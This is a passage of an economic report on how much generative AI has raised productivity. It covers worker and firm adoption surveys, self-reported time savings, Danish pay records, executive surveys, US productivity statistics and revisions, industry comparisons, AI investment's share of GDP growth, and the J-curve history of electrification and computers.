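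In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask people whether they used generative AI for their job in the previous week. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey's figures up to the second quarter of 2026.

Other surveys cover firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the US Census Bureau's figure, and *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) gives the EU's.

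| Who counts as a user | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workers who ever use AI at work | August 2026 | 63% | SurveyMonkey |
| US employees who use AI at least a few times a year | February 2026 | 50% | Tech Newsday |
| US workers who used generative AI for their job last week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% | The FRED Blog |
| US employees who use AI daily | February 2026 | 13% | Tech Newsday |
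| EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 2025 | 20% | *From Exposure to Adoption* |
| US firms that use AI | End of 2025 | 18% | Allen |

Definitions explain only some of the disagreement. SurveyMonkey found that 29% of workers use AI daily, more than twice Gallup's share six months earlier. Question order can also affect the results. Bick and colleagues first reported that 23% of workers used generative AI weekly in the second half of 2024. They later changed the order of their questions and revised the 2024 results, and their series now starts at 28%. The 5-point revision is nearly half the growth the survey has recorded since.

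Firm surveys give lower figures for AI use than worker surveys mainly because they count every firm once, whatever its size. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 5 employees each and one firm with 955, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, but more than 95% of employees work for an adopter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) finds that larger US firms generally report more use. Employees also use chatbots that their employers never bought or approved. In a Gallup survey from the second quarter of 2026, quoted by Human Progress, 47% of employees said their organization had integrated AI tools.

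A productivity estimate depends more on how much people use AI than on whether they use it. In the Real-Time Population Survey, generative AI assisted only 6.3% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024. Use is also limited within occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI for more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half do so for less than 3% of tasks.

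### From hours saved to a gain in output

Since November 2024, Bick and colleagues have also asked weekly users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that, in the first results, users saved an average of 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours. It had risen to 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, according to the bank's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

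The economists converted the 1.4% into a productivity gain in two steps. They weighted each person's saved hours by that person's wage, on the assumption that an hour of a better-paid worker's time produces more. AI users earn more than average, so this raised the saving to 1.9%. They then multiplied by labor's share of costs, using the 0.57 from Acemoglu's first draft:

0.57 × 1.9% = 1.1%

If firms later add capital in proportion, the gain in output per hour rises back to 1.9%.

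The 1.1% productivity gain is a total for the two years after ChatGPT's release, not a yearly rate. A year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) raised the estimate to as much as 1.3%. If the ratio between hours saved and productivity has stayed the same, the time saving reported in mid-2026 implies a gain of about 1.7%. Each total works out to roughly half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. If the St. Louis Fed estimate is right, the US gain within two years exceeded 0.66%, Acemoglu's upper limit for ten years.

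That conclusion assumes, among other things, that people can judge how long their work would have taken without AI. The programmers in METR's first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. Respondents to the American survey also can't report that AI slowed them down, because the lowest answer is less than one additional hour. But the highest answer is more than four hours, which may hide some very large savings. The respondents come from an online panel that isn't a random sample of the population, although Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* matches the sample to the population by age, education, income and other characteristics.

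A Korean survey gives some reassurance about the size of the saving. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, asked 5,512 workers how AI had changed the time they spent on each main task, and allowed them to report increases. About half of the users reported almost no change. The average saving was 3.8% among weekly users and 1.4% across all workers, the same as in the first American survey. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so they could share the same bias.

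### What people do with the saved time

The 1.1% estimate also assumes that people spend every saved hour on equally valuable work. The St. Louis Fed economists warned that workers might instead spend the saved time on leisure at work, especially if their employers don't know they are using AI.

Suh and Oh asked people to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, practically zero. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers have mainly used AI to make their jobs easier rather than to produce more.

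The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Two people could become equally productive with AI, but one might finish the usual reports in 20% less time while the other works the same hours and writes 25% more reports. The first would say they had saved time but not produced more, and the second would say the reverse. Among people like these, the correlation between time saved and extra output would be negative even though everyone had become more productive. Errors in people's guesses would also push it toward zero. The increase in leisure is better evidence, but it accounts for less than half of the 3.8% saving.

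In a large survey of Danish workers in late 2024, 85% of chatbot users said they had used the time they saved for other tasks, and about 30% said they had spent more time on the same tasks. Fewer than 10% reported more breaks or leisure. Workers may underreport breaks, and moving to another task raises output only if that task is worth doing. If only half of the saved time went to equally valuable work, the St. Louis Fed's estimate of a 1.1% productivity gain would fall to about 0.55%.

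AI can also create work for people who don't use it. The American calculation assumes that non-users save no time, so it leaves out any time they lose. In Denmark, 4% of non-users said chatbots had given them new work. Among teachers who had never used one, the share was 10%, and much of the new work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out improvements in the quality of work and gains from AI that serves customers directly. The shopping chatbot in Fang and colleagues' experiments raised sales without saving any employee's time, so no worker would have reported the gain in a survey like this.

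### Pay and hours in Danish records

The answers about saved time in Denmark come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which also compares what workers said with official records. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI can help with, including accounting, software development, teaching and customer support. Denmark's statistics office linked the answers to monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

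Chatbot users earned more than similar people who didn't use chatbots, by about 9% if their employers encouraged AI and 4% if not. But the gap predated ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences, the method of the customer-support study, to compare how each group's pay changed after November 2022. They found no effect of chatbot use on pay or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects above 2%.

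The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect on pay, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed people at the same rate as others. RFBerlin, which published the study, reports that 98% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

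The records do show that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release. The pay of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that AI raised their pay, because people often change occupation to earn more even without AI.

### Why output can rise while pay stays the same

A worker's output can rise without a matching rise in pay, at least within two years. If AI lets a worker produce 5% more and the employer passes on a tenth of the gain, the worker's pay rises by 0.5%, too little for the Danish study to detect. The rest may become profit or lower prices for customers. An earlier version of the study estimated that only 3% to 7% of the time saved led to higher pay, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

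Recorded hours are no better as a measure of output. The Danish result suggests that AI didn't shorten people's paid working week by much. They may have produced more in the same hours, or produced the same amount and taken longer breaks. Company revenue would help distinguish these cases, but the study's financial data ended in 2022.

Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect that AI had on both groups equally, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked at the 11 occupations as a whole. These accounted for a stable 20% of all Danish hours and earnings before and after chatbots arrived, which gives no sign that AI changed pay for everyone in them.

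The study rules out the possibility that chatbots made users 5% more productive and employers passed on the whole gain in pay by the end of 2024, because raises that large would have shown up clearly. Under standard economic theory, it is somewhat surprising that people who took up AI on their own got no raise, because they could take their new skill to another employer and ask for more. This could mean that people overestimate how much AI helps them, that employers can't see who has become more productive, or that workers are content with an easier job at the same pay.

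Better-paid people were more likely to use chatbots, so the 9% pay gap in 2024 does not show that chatbots made people much more productive. Economists face the same problem when they compare firms that use AI with firms that don't.

### What executives reported

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Executives know their firm's sales and staffing, which most employees can't see. More than 80% said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

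A technology newsletter, TBPN Digest (2026), objected that executives may not notice how much their staff get from AI, for example when agents work overnight. Executives could miss some gains, particularly small ones. Most would probably notice a large rise in sales or fall in costs, although they might credit it to something other than AI.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 finance executives, mostly American, to estimate how much AI had changed output per worker at their firms in 2025. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change to get an implied productivity gain. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and its workforce by 1%, for example, the implied gain was 2%.

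| Average gain in output per worker from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The implied gain for 2025 ranged from about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services to 0.8% in finance. These averages include firms that spent nothing on AI. Among firms that invested in it, the implied gains were 0.8% to 1.5%, depending on the industry.

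Baslandze and colleagues think the direct estimates are higher because better work takes time to bring in revenue. They point out that the direct estimate for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain expected for 2026, which fits a delay of about a year. But the same executives gave both numbers at the same time. If they were too optimistic about what AI had already done, they could easily be too optimistic about next year's sales. Their past forecasts of their firms' total sales have been good, which gives some support to their expectations, but the part due to AI is much harder to forecast.

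According to CIO Dive, the St. Louis Fed studied earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. It found that about 95% of discussions of AI and productivity concerned future gains, compared with about 75% of other discussions of productivity.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it includes sales taken from rivals, and it can stay flat while output rises if AI lets a firm cut its prices. The survey's answers were also coarse. Executives chose ranges such as 1% to 5%, which the researchers counted as 3%, or "little to no change", which they counted as zero. If a fifth of firms reported a 1% to 5% increase in revenue and no change in staff, and the rest reported no change in either, the average gain would be 0.6%. An average of that size is therefore compatible with more than 80% of executives seeing no effect.

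### How European adopters can be 4% more productive

Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in data on more than 12,000 European firms. They estimated that adopting AI raised a firm's labor productivity by about 4%. Because productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, they predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which the European firm's own success shouldn't affect. This method is more convincing than simply comparing adopters with other firms, but it could still mislead if the kinds of firms that adopted AI on both continents were also growing for some other reason.

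The 4% applies only to adopters, while the executive surveys average over all firms. About 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. If each of them gained 4% and the others gained nothing, the average across firms would be:

0.20 × 4% = 0.8%

With the 2024 adoption rate of 13.5%, the average gain for the economy would be about 0.5%. Both figures are close to the American executives' implied gain of 0.6% for 2025. This average would be higher if adopters are larger than other firms, because they would account for more than 20% of output.

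The studies also cover different lengths of time. The 4% is a difference in level, which adopters may have built up over several years, partly with kinds of AI that predate ChatGPT. Baslandze and colleagues asked about a single year. Three years at the 0.8% to 1.5% they found among firms that had invested in AI would compound to between 2.4% and 4.6%. But there is no evidence that American firms had three such years, and the answers to Yotzov and colleagues' survey suggest that most firms didn't.

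Executives also had to separate AI's effect from everything else their firm was doing. A statistical comparison may credit AI with some of the effect of the software, data and training that firms buy along with it. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the gain came from more capital per worker, whereas in the American survey extra capital explained only about 15% of the gain. If adopters produce more partly because they have more capital, their gain in total factor productivity is smaller than 4%.

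The 4% gain in the European result applies to firms that have already adopted AI. Europe as a whole would become 4% more productive only if every firm adopted it and gained as much, but early adopters probably have the most to gain.

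## National productivity statistics from 2023 to 2026

If workers' reports of saved time are accurate, AI has been adding roughly half a percentage point a year to US productivity. National statistics don't rely on workers' guesses, and they can show whether output per hour has grown faster, but not why. US labor productivity has grown faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

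### Output per hour since the pandemic

The table shows annual productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures in March 2026 and has since revised those for the last two years.

| Year | Output | Hours worked | Labor productivity | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% | |
| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% | |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | |
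| 2024 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | about 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% | about 2.3% |

Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* reports that the figure for 2025 was cut to 2.1% later in March. In November, the Bureau raised its figures for both years by 0.2 points.

With these revisions, productivity grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 2022 to 2025, one percentage point faster than in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. That comparison overstates the improvement, because productivity had just fallen and part of the later growth was a recovery. Measured from 2020, the average is only about 1.6%, but 2020 is also a poor starting point because the pandemic distorted the figures. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Syverson (2026) dates the faster growth from mid-2022, after most of these distortions had passed, and puts it at about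 2.2% a year. The Bureau gets the same rate by measuring from the end of 2019. This is about 0.7 points above the previous cycle's 1.5%.

Syverson adds that TFP shows the same pattern, so extra capital per worker doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

Productivity appears to have jumped again in the most recent quarter, the third of 2026, rising at an annualized 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected 2.8%. GDP grew at an annualized 4.3% in the same quarter, up from 2.2% the quarter before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

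Year-over-year productivity growth slowed from 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.2% in the second. In the third quarter it was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The earlier rates were higher because they still included the middle of 2025, when productivity grew at annualized rates of more than 4% for two consecutive quarters.

Manufacturing has contributed little to the acceleration. Its productivity has grown only 0.4% a year since the end of 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2.1%, and it rose at an annualized rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

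Europe had no comparable pickup in 2023 and 2024. Output per hour in the euro area and the UK was roughly flat, although firms there could buy the same AI models as American firms. European firms used AI somewhat less, but few firms anywhere were using it heavily then, so other differences between the economies, such as Europe's energy crisis, probably explain most of the gap.

### A recount of hours

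The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates hours worked mainly from a monthly survey of employers, and once a year it corrects the survey against a much fuller count of jobs. In March 2026 this correction lowered estimated hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. The output estimates didn't change, so estimated productivity went up. For the third quarter of 2025, the Bureau raised its estimate of annualized productivity growth from 4.9% to 5.2%.

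Two months earlier, the Bureau had also incorporated revised output figures, which raised growth in 2023 from 1.8% to 2.0%. The two releases changed the estimated size of the acceleration that economists were trying to explain.

| Figures published | Yearly growth since the end of 2019 | Gap over the previous cycle's 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| 8 January 2026 | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
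| 5 March 2026 | 2.2% | 0.7 points |

Revisions account for only part of this, because each release also added a new quarter of growth. In the figures available at the end of 2025, output per hour was about 1.6% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. In those available by March 2026, it was about 4.2% higher. Without any new evidence about AI itself, an economist who credited AI with half of the extra output would have raised the estimate of its effect from 0.8% to 2.1%.

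Estimates for single quarters are even less reliable. In May, the Bureau's first estimate of productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026 was an annualized 0.8%, according to the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau lowered this estimate in June, after revised data cut GDP growth for the quarter from 2.0% to 1.6%. In August the Bureau raised it by 0.5 points, back to 0.8%, according to the Department of Labor (2026). The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was only revised down, from 2.8% to 1.8% in the second estimate, and then to 1.6% by August, as listed in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

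### Whether AI came early enough

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on US productivity had become visible. New data had just shown that employers added far fewer jobs in 2025 than previously reported, while output had kept growing. He estimated that productivity had risen about 2.7% that year, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The official figure was later put at about 2.3%, which makes the improvement over that average roughly a third smaller than he estimated. It is still a clear improvement, but he showed only that firms produced more per hour, and AI is one of several possible reasons.

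Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, changed his mind in March and accepted that AI was raising national productivity. He later estimated the gain at about half a percentage point in total, not per year. Faster growth since mid-2022 has raised output per hour about 3% above its old trend, so on Furman's estimate AI accounts for about a sixth of the extra output and other causes account for the rest.

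The main evidence for other causes is timing. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Syverson points out that AI investment was still small compared with the economy. At about the same time as growth picked up, Americans had also begun changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased. People who move to better-suited jobs often produce more, and so do new firms that replace weaker ones.

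Federal Reserve economists reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper published in November 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has causes older than generative AI. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They completed most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter. They also expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually, so they disagree with the optimists mainly about its effect so far.

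The timing of the acceleration is good evidence of what started it, but weaker evidence of what has sustained it. Suppose that new businesses and better job matches added 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth in 2023 but only 0.3 in 2026, while AI's contribution rose from zero to 0.4. Their combined contribution would be the same in both years, and the national figures would not show when AI became the larger contributor. Syverson allows for this possibility and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the fast growth lasts.

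The surveys of workers fit this second possibility fairly well. Taken at face value, they imply half a point a year, which is most of the 0.7-point acceleration. But this possibility requires the post-pandemic changes to have faded just as AI use grew. Nobody has measured how quickly they faded, so we can't tell from timing alone how much AI contributed in 2025 or 2026.

### Whether heavy users of AI improved most

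A general economic boom raises productivity in many industries, while a boom caused by AI should be strongest where firms use AI most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, looked for that pattern in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* by combining productivity data for each industry with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. They found that from late 2023 to mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher.

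That relationship is much too strong to be the effect of AI alone. In the European study by Aldasoro and colleagues, adopting AI made a firm about 4% more productive. If another 10% of an industry's firms adopted AI and built up that gain over three years, they would add only about 0.13 points a year to the industry's growth, a fifteenth of what the Kansas City economists found. More likely, industries that were already growing quickly, such as software, were also the first to adopt AI. Çakır Melek and Miller warn that the causation could run in either direction.

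Their second test deals with part of this problem by measuring changes in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth, which combines the industry's own growth with its size. They compared the recent contribution with the average for 2010 to 2019, so an industry that had always grown quickly would show no change. AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in these changes between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using AI less.

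The same study shows that the acceleration came from a small part of the economy. The industries that contributed least, which together make up 64% of the economy, added nothing on balance to productivity growth from 2022 to 2025, and the rest accounted for all of it. The four largest contributors were retail, information, real estate, and professional and technical services, all of which had also led before the pandemic. Early adopters of AI could produce this pattern, but retailers and mining companies, which also contributed more than before, aren't heavy users.

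Syverson's results also depend heavily on retail. Like the Kansas City economists, he compared AI use with the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth, but his recent period ran from 2019 to 2025. Sectors that used more AI improved more, though the relationship was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. It was more than twice as strong when he excluded retail, where productivity growth rose sharply but AI use was low. Syverson acknowledges that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. Half of his recent period also came before ChatGPT, so even a strong relationship would have been hard to attribute to generative AI.

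Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board sorted sectors into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. The most exposed group had the fastest productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. If AI were having a large effect, the most exposed group's lead in growth should have widened. Goldman Sachs, which made the largest forecast of 2023, reported in March 2026 that it had found no relationship between AI and productivity across the economy.

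These results are strong evidence against a large effect, but they do little to rule out a small one. Suppose 30% of firms in one industry use AI and 10% in another, and adopters become 4% more productive over three years. The first industry would gain 1.2% and the second 0.4%, a difference of less than 0.3 points a year. An industry's productivity growth can change by far more than that for unrelated reasons. In manufacturing, it went from −2.1% in 2022 to 2.0% in 2025. With only a few dozen industries to compare, an effect the size of Furman's estimate would be very hard to detect.

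Comparisons between industries also miss any gain that is equally large in every industry, because they measure only differences. They can attribute other gains to the wrong industry. If a software company uses AI to write a better inventory program and charges the same price for it, the productivity gain may appear among the retailers who buy it, making retail look like a sector that improved without AI.

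Price changes also make productivity hard to measure. Statisticians often estimate the output of services by dividing revenue by a price index. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. If statisticians treat such an increase as inflation when customers are paying for a better product, they understate output and productivity.

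### The boom in the information sector

The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, shows the clearest sign of an AI effect of any sector. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Across the whole economy, it rose 2.17%.

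The information sector has long grown fast, so it is fairer to compare it with its own past. Its output per worker grew by an average of 7.68% a year from 2010 to 2026, and growth in the latest year was about 6 points above that average.

The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but in the St. Louis Fed's data each of them produces about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of inflation-adjusted output. Six extra points of growth in 7% of the economy add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, more than half of the 0.7-point acceleration. This estimate is somewhat high because the sector's share of output is smaller at current prices.

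A single year's result could be due to chance. It also isn't clear whether the sector is benefiting from using AI or from selling it. Companies that develop AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. When such a company doubles its subscriptions without doubling its staff, its output per worker rises even if its customers are no more productive.

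Something similar happened with computers in the second half of the 1990s, when the industries that made information technology were the largest source of TFP growth. Economists found little evidence that the technology raised TFP among the firms that bought it. AI could likewise raise national productivity through the companies that produce it. The forecasts of 2023 and 2024 mostly left out this effect, because they estimated how much time AI would save its users.

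### A result that depends on one sector

That history of computing comes from *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, the most detailed official attempt to find AI in the national accounts. In it, Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, used data on 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023.

They divided the economy into 19 sectors, ranked them by the share of companies that reported using AI in 2022, and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. They then used difference-in-differences, the method used in the customer-support and Danish studies, to test whether industries in those sectors did better in 2022 and 2023 than expected from their past performance, compared with all other industries.

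In the main version, total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in AI-intensive industries than it otherwise would have, and labor productivity about 1 point faster. The TFP result was highly statistically significant, and if it were right, AI's effect would already have been very large by 2023.

The simple averages in the study give a different impression.

| Average yearly growth | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
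|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 |
| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

Labor productivity growth barely increased in the AI-intensive industries. Nearly all of the difference between them and other industries arose because labor productivity stopped growing in the others. Weaker growth in the other industries also accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in TFP. The method assumes that without AI both groups would have departed from their past trends by the same amount. This is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when restaurants and airlines were still recovering from the pandemic and software companies had much less to recover from.

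The size of the effect is also hard to believe. A sector could enter the top group with as few as 7.1% of its companies using AI, and companies that had only tested AI counted as users. If 10% of a sector's companies used AI and produced 10% of its output, they would have needed TFP gains of 20 points a year to raise the whole sector's TFP by 2 points a year. If they were large companies that produced half of the output, they would still have needed gains of 4 points a year.

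Highfill and Samuels then repeated the analysis with AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. The estimated effects on productivity were still positive, but neither was statistically significant. Both versions count information, real estate, professional services and company management as AI-intensive. The only difference is that the 2018 group includes finance and insurance in place of private education. A result that loses significance when one sector is swapped for another is too fragile to support a claim about AI in general.

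In both versions, labor contributed less to growth in AI-intensive industries than in others, as one would expect if AI let firms manage with fewer workers. In the main version, the AI-intensive industries also added less computing equipment than expected, which is puzzling. The economists call the work preliminary and list several remaining problems. For example, they gave every industry equal weight regardless of size and didn't separate companies that make AI from those that use it.

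The study provides very little evidence about generative AI because its data end in 2023. ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022, so almost half of the test period came before the technology was in wide use.

A second study from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, has newer data on AI. It compares how often workers and firms used AI in 2025 and early 2026 with growth in employment, earnings and output from 2016 to 2024. Because the growth came before the measured AI use, that use can't have caused it. The comparison can still show whether AI has spread fastest in places and industries that were already doing well. If it has, the results of the other industry studies could be misleading.

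### Correcting for the business cycle

Productivity also rises when firms work their staff and equipment harder. If a restaurant serves 220 dinners in an evening instead of 200 with the same cooks and kitchen, its output per hour rises 10%, but only because more customers came, and the gain will disappear when business slows.

Utilization-adjusted TFP is meant to remove such changes. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes the best-known version for the US. Nobody can observe directly how hard people and machines are working, so its economists infer it mainly from hours per worker, on the reasoning that busy firms lengthen the working week before they hire. They then subtract the estimate from ordinary TFP growth:

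adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

If TFP grows 1.5% and utilization rises 1%, the adjusted figure is 0.5%.

The adjusted measure has been slowing, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a commentary from the fund manager GSFM. GSFM concludes that AI's long-run benefits are still "an early promise" and attributes the strong official figures for 2025 mostly to very low hiring and to investment in data centers, which added to output without needing many workers.

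Output per hour can rise for a year or two when firms with growing sales put off hiring, but it will fall back when they catch up on hiring. If that happened in 2025, the year's productivity gain had little to do with AI.

The second part is weaker. Suppose an economy produces $100,000 in 1,000 hours of work, and a highly automated factory then adds $1,000 of computer equipment with 2 more hours. Output rises 1% and hours only 0.2%, so productivity rises 0.8%. But this happens only if the factory is in the country, and the US imports much of the equipment in its data centers.

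A slowdown in adjusted TFP is therefore a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration, but it isn't decisive. The measure can move a lot from one quarter to the next, and its accuracy depends on the link between working hours and effort, which AI could disturb. If people finish their work sooner and go home earlier, the method would count the shorter week as slack and overstate the underlying improvement. If AI instead lets a firm handle more orders while its remaining staff work longer, the method would count some of the gain as temporary.

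It also measures something different from the comparison in Syverson's essay. TFP growth could have been faster on average since 2022 than in the 2010s even if it slowed within the past year or two.

### How much AI investment added to GDP

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 varied widely. Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of the year. In early 2026, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had added basically zero to growth in 2025.

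Both can be right because they measure different things. Suppose GDP grows by $500 billion in a year. Spending on software, computers and data centers rises by $300 billion, including $100 billion for ordinary software and office computers that firms would have bought anyway. Imports of computers and chips for data centers rise by $180 billion.

| What is counted | Amount | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
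| All software, computers and data centers | $300 billion | 60% |
| The same, minus imports | $120 billion | 24% |
| AI-related spending only, minus imports | $20 billion | 4% |

Furman's figure resembles the first row. It includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI and doesn't subtract imports. Hatzius's figure is closer to the last row.

Investment's share of GDP growth also depends on the period measured, and it can be very high simply because the rest of the economy did badly. GDP grew slowly in the first half of 2025, partly because of the rush of imports ahead of new tariffs. If investment adds 0.9 points to growth, that is 90% of the total when GDP grows 1% but only 30% when it grows 3%.

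Soto and colleagues use a method between these extremes. They add up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtract an estimate of the related net imports. By their count, these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computers adding the most. The net amount varied widely, and in quarters when imports rose sharply, the increase offset much of the investment. The count includes ordinary software, so it is too broad to measure AI alone. Counting only the spending above the projected pre-2023 trend could narrow it, but this becomes less reliable each year as other things change.

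The right measure of AI's direct contribution to US GDP is the figure net of imports. Even that figure doesn't measure how much lower GDP would have been without AI, because some of the builders, electricians and money would have gone into other projects.

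## Why gains may arrive late: computers, electricity and the J-curve

Four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about whether AI has noticeably affected national productivity. Defenders of the optimistic forecasts reply that a slow start is normal. Factories had electric motors, and offices had computers, for many years before productivity growth rose, because firms first had to reorganize their work. If AI follows the same pattern, weak early results are poor evidence about its eventual effect. But a technology that never raises productivity would also have weak early results, so the argument needs a timetable and a way to test it.

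### Computers and electric motors

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). Economists call this the Solow paradox. The American productivity boom began only in the second half of the 1990s, about 15 years after the personal computer went on sale.

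One explanation is that computers still made up only a small share of GDP and the capital stock. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999), a review of the usual explanations, starts with this one. In 1979, computers and other office machinery provided only 1.5% of the services that American firms got from their equipment. Even an excellent return on so little equipment would hardly have changed the national total.

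The economic historian Paul David based another explanation on the electrification of factories. According to *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), electric motors became available to factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but US productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing TFP grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

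In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from a central engine to the machines. When they added electric motors, many owners at first kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. In the 1920s, firms increasingly gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-story buildings, place the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without shutting down the whole plant.

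Manufacturers had waited partly because their old factories still worked, which made replacing them unprofitable, and partly because electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over half in 1919, about the threshold in Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast, to nearly 80% in 1929.

### How the J-curve works

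Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute part of the delay to measurement error. In Sytsma's example, statisticians count the $100 million a company spends on a factory as investment, but treat much of the same sum spent on developing an AI model, redesigning work and retraining staff as an operating cost, although the company expects to benefit for years.

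Suppose a firm's staff work 1,000 hours a year and produce $100 of output an hour, and AI immediately makes them 10% more productive. In the first year they spend 100 hours designing new procedures and learning to use them. In the second year they spend all their time serving customers, and the procedures add another $12,000 of output before going out of date.

| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
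| Hours serving customers | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hours designing and learning procedures | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Output that statisticians count | $100,000 | $99,000 | $122,000 |
| Measured productivity, per hour | $100 | $99 | $122 |
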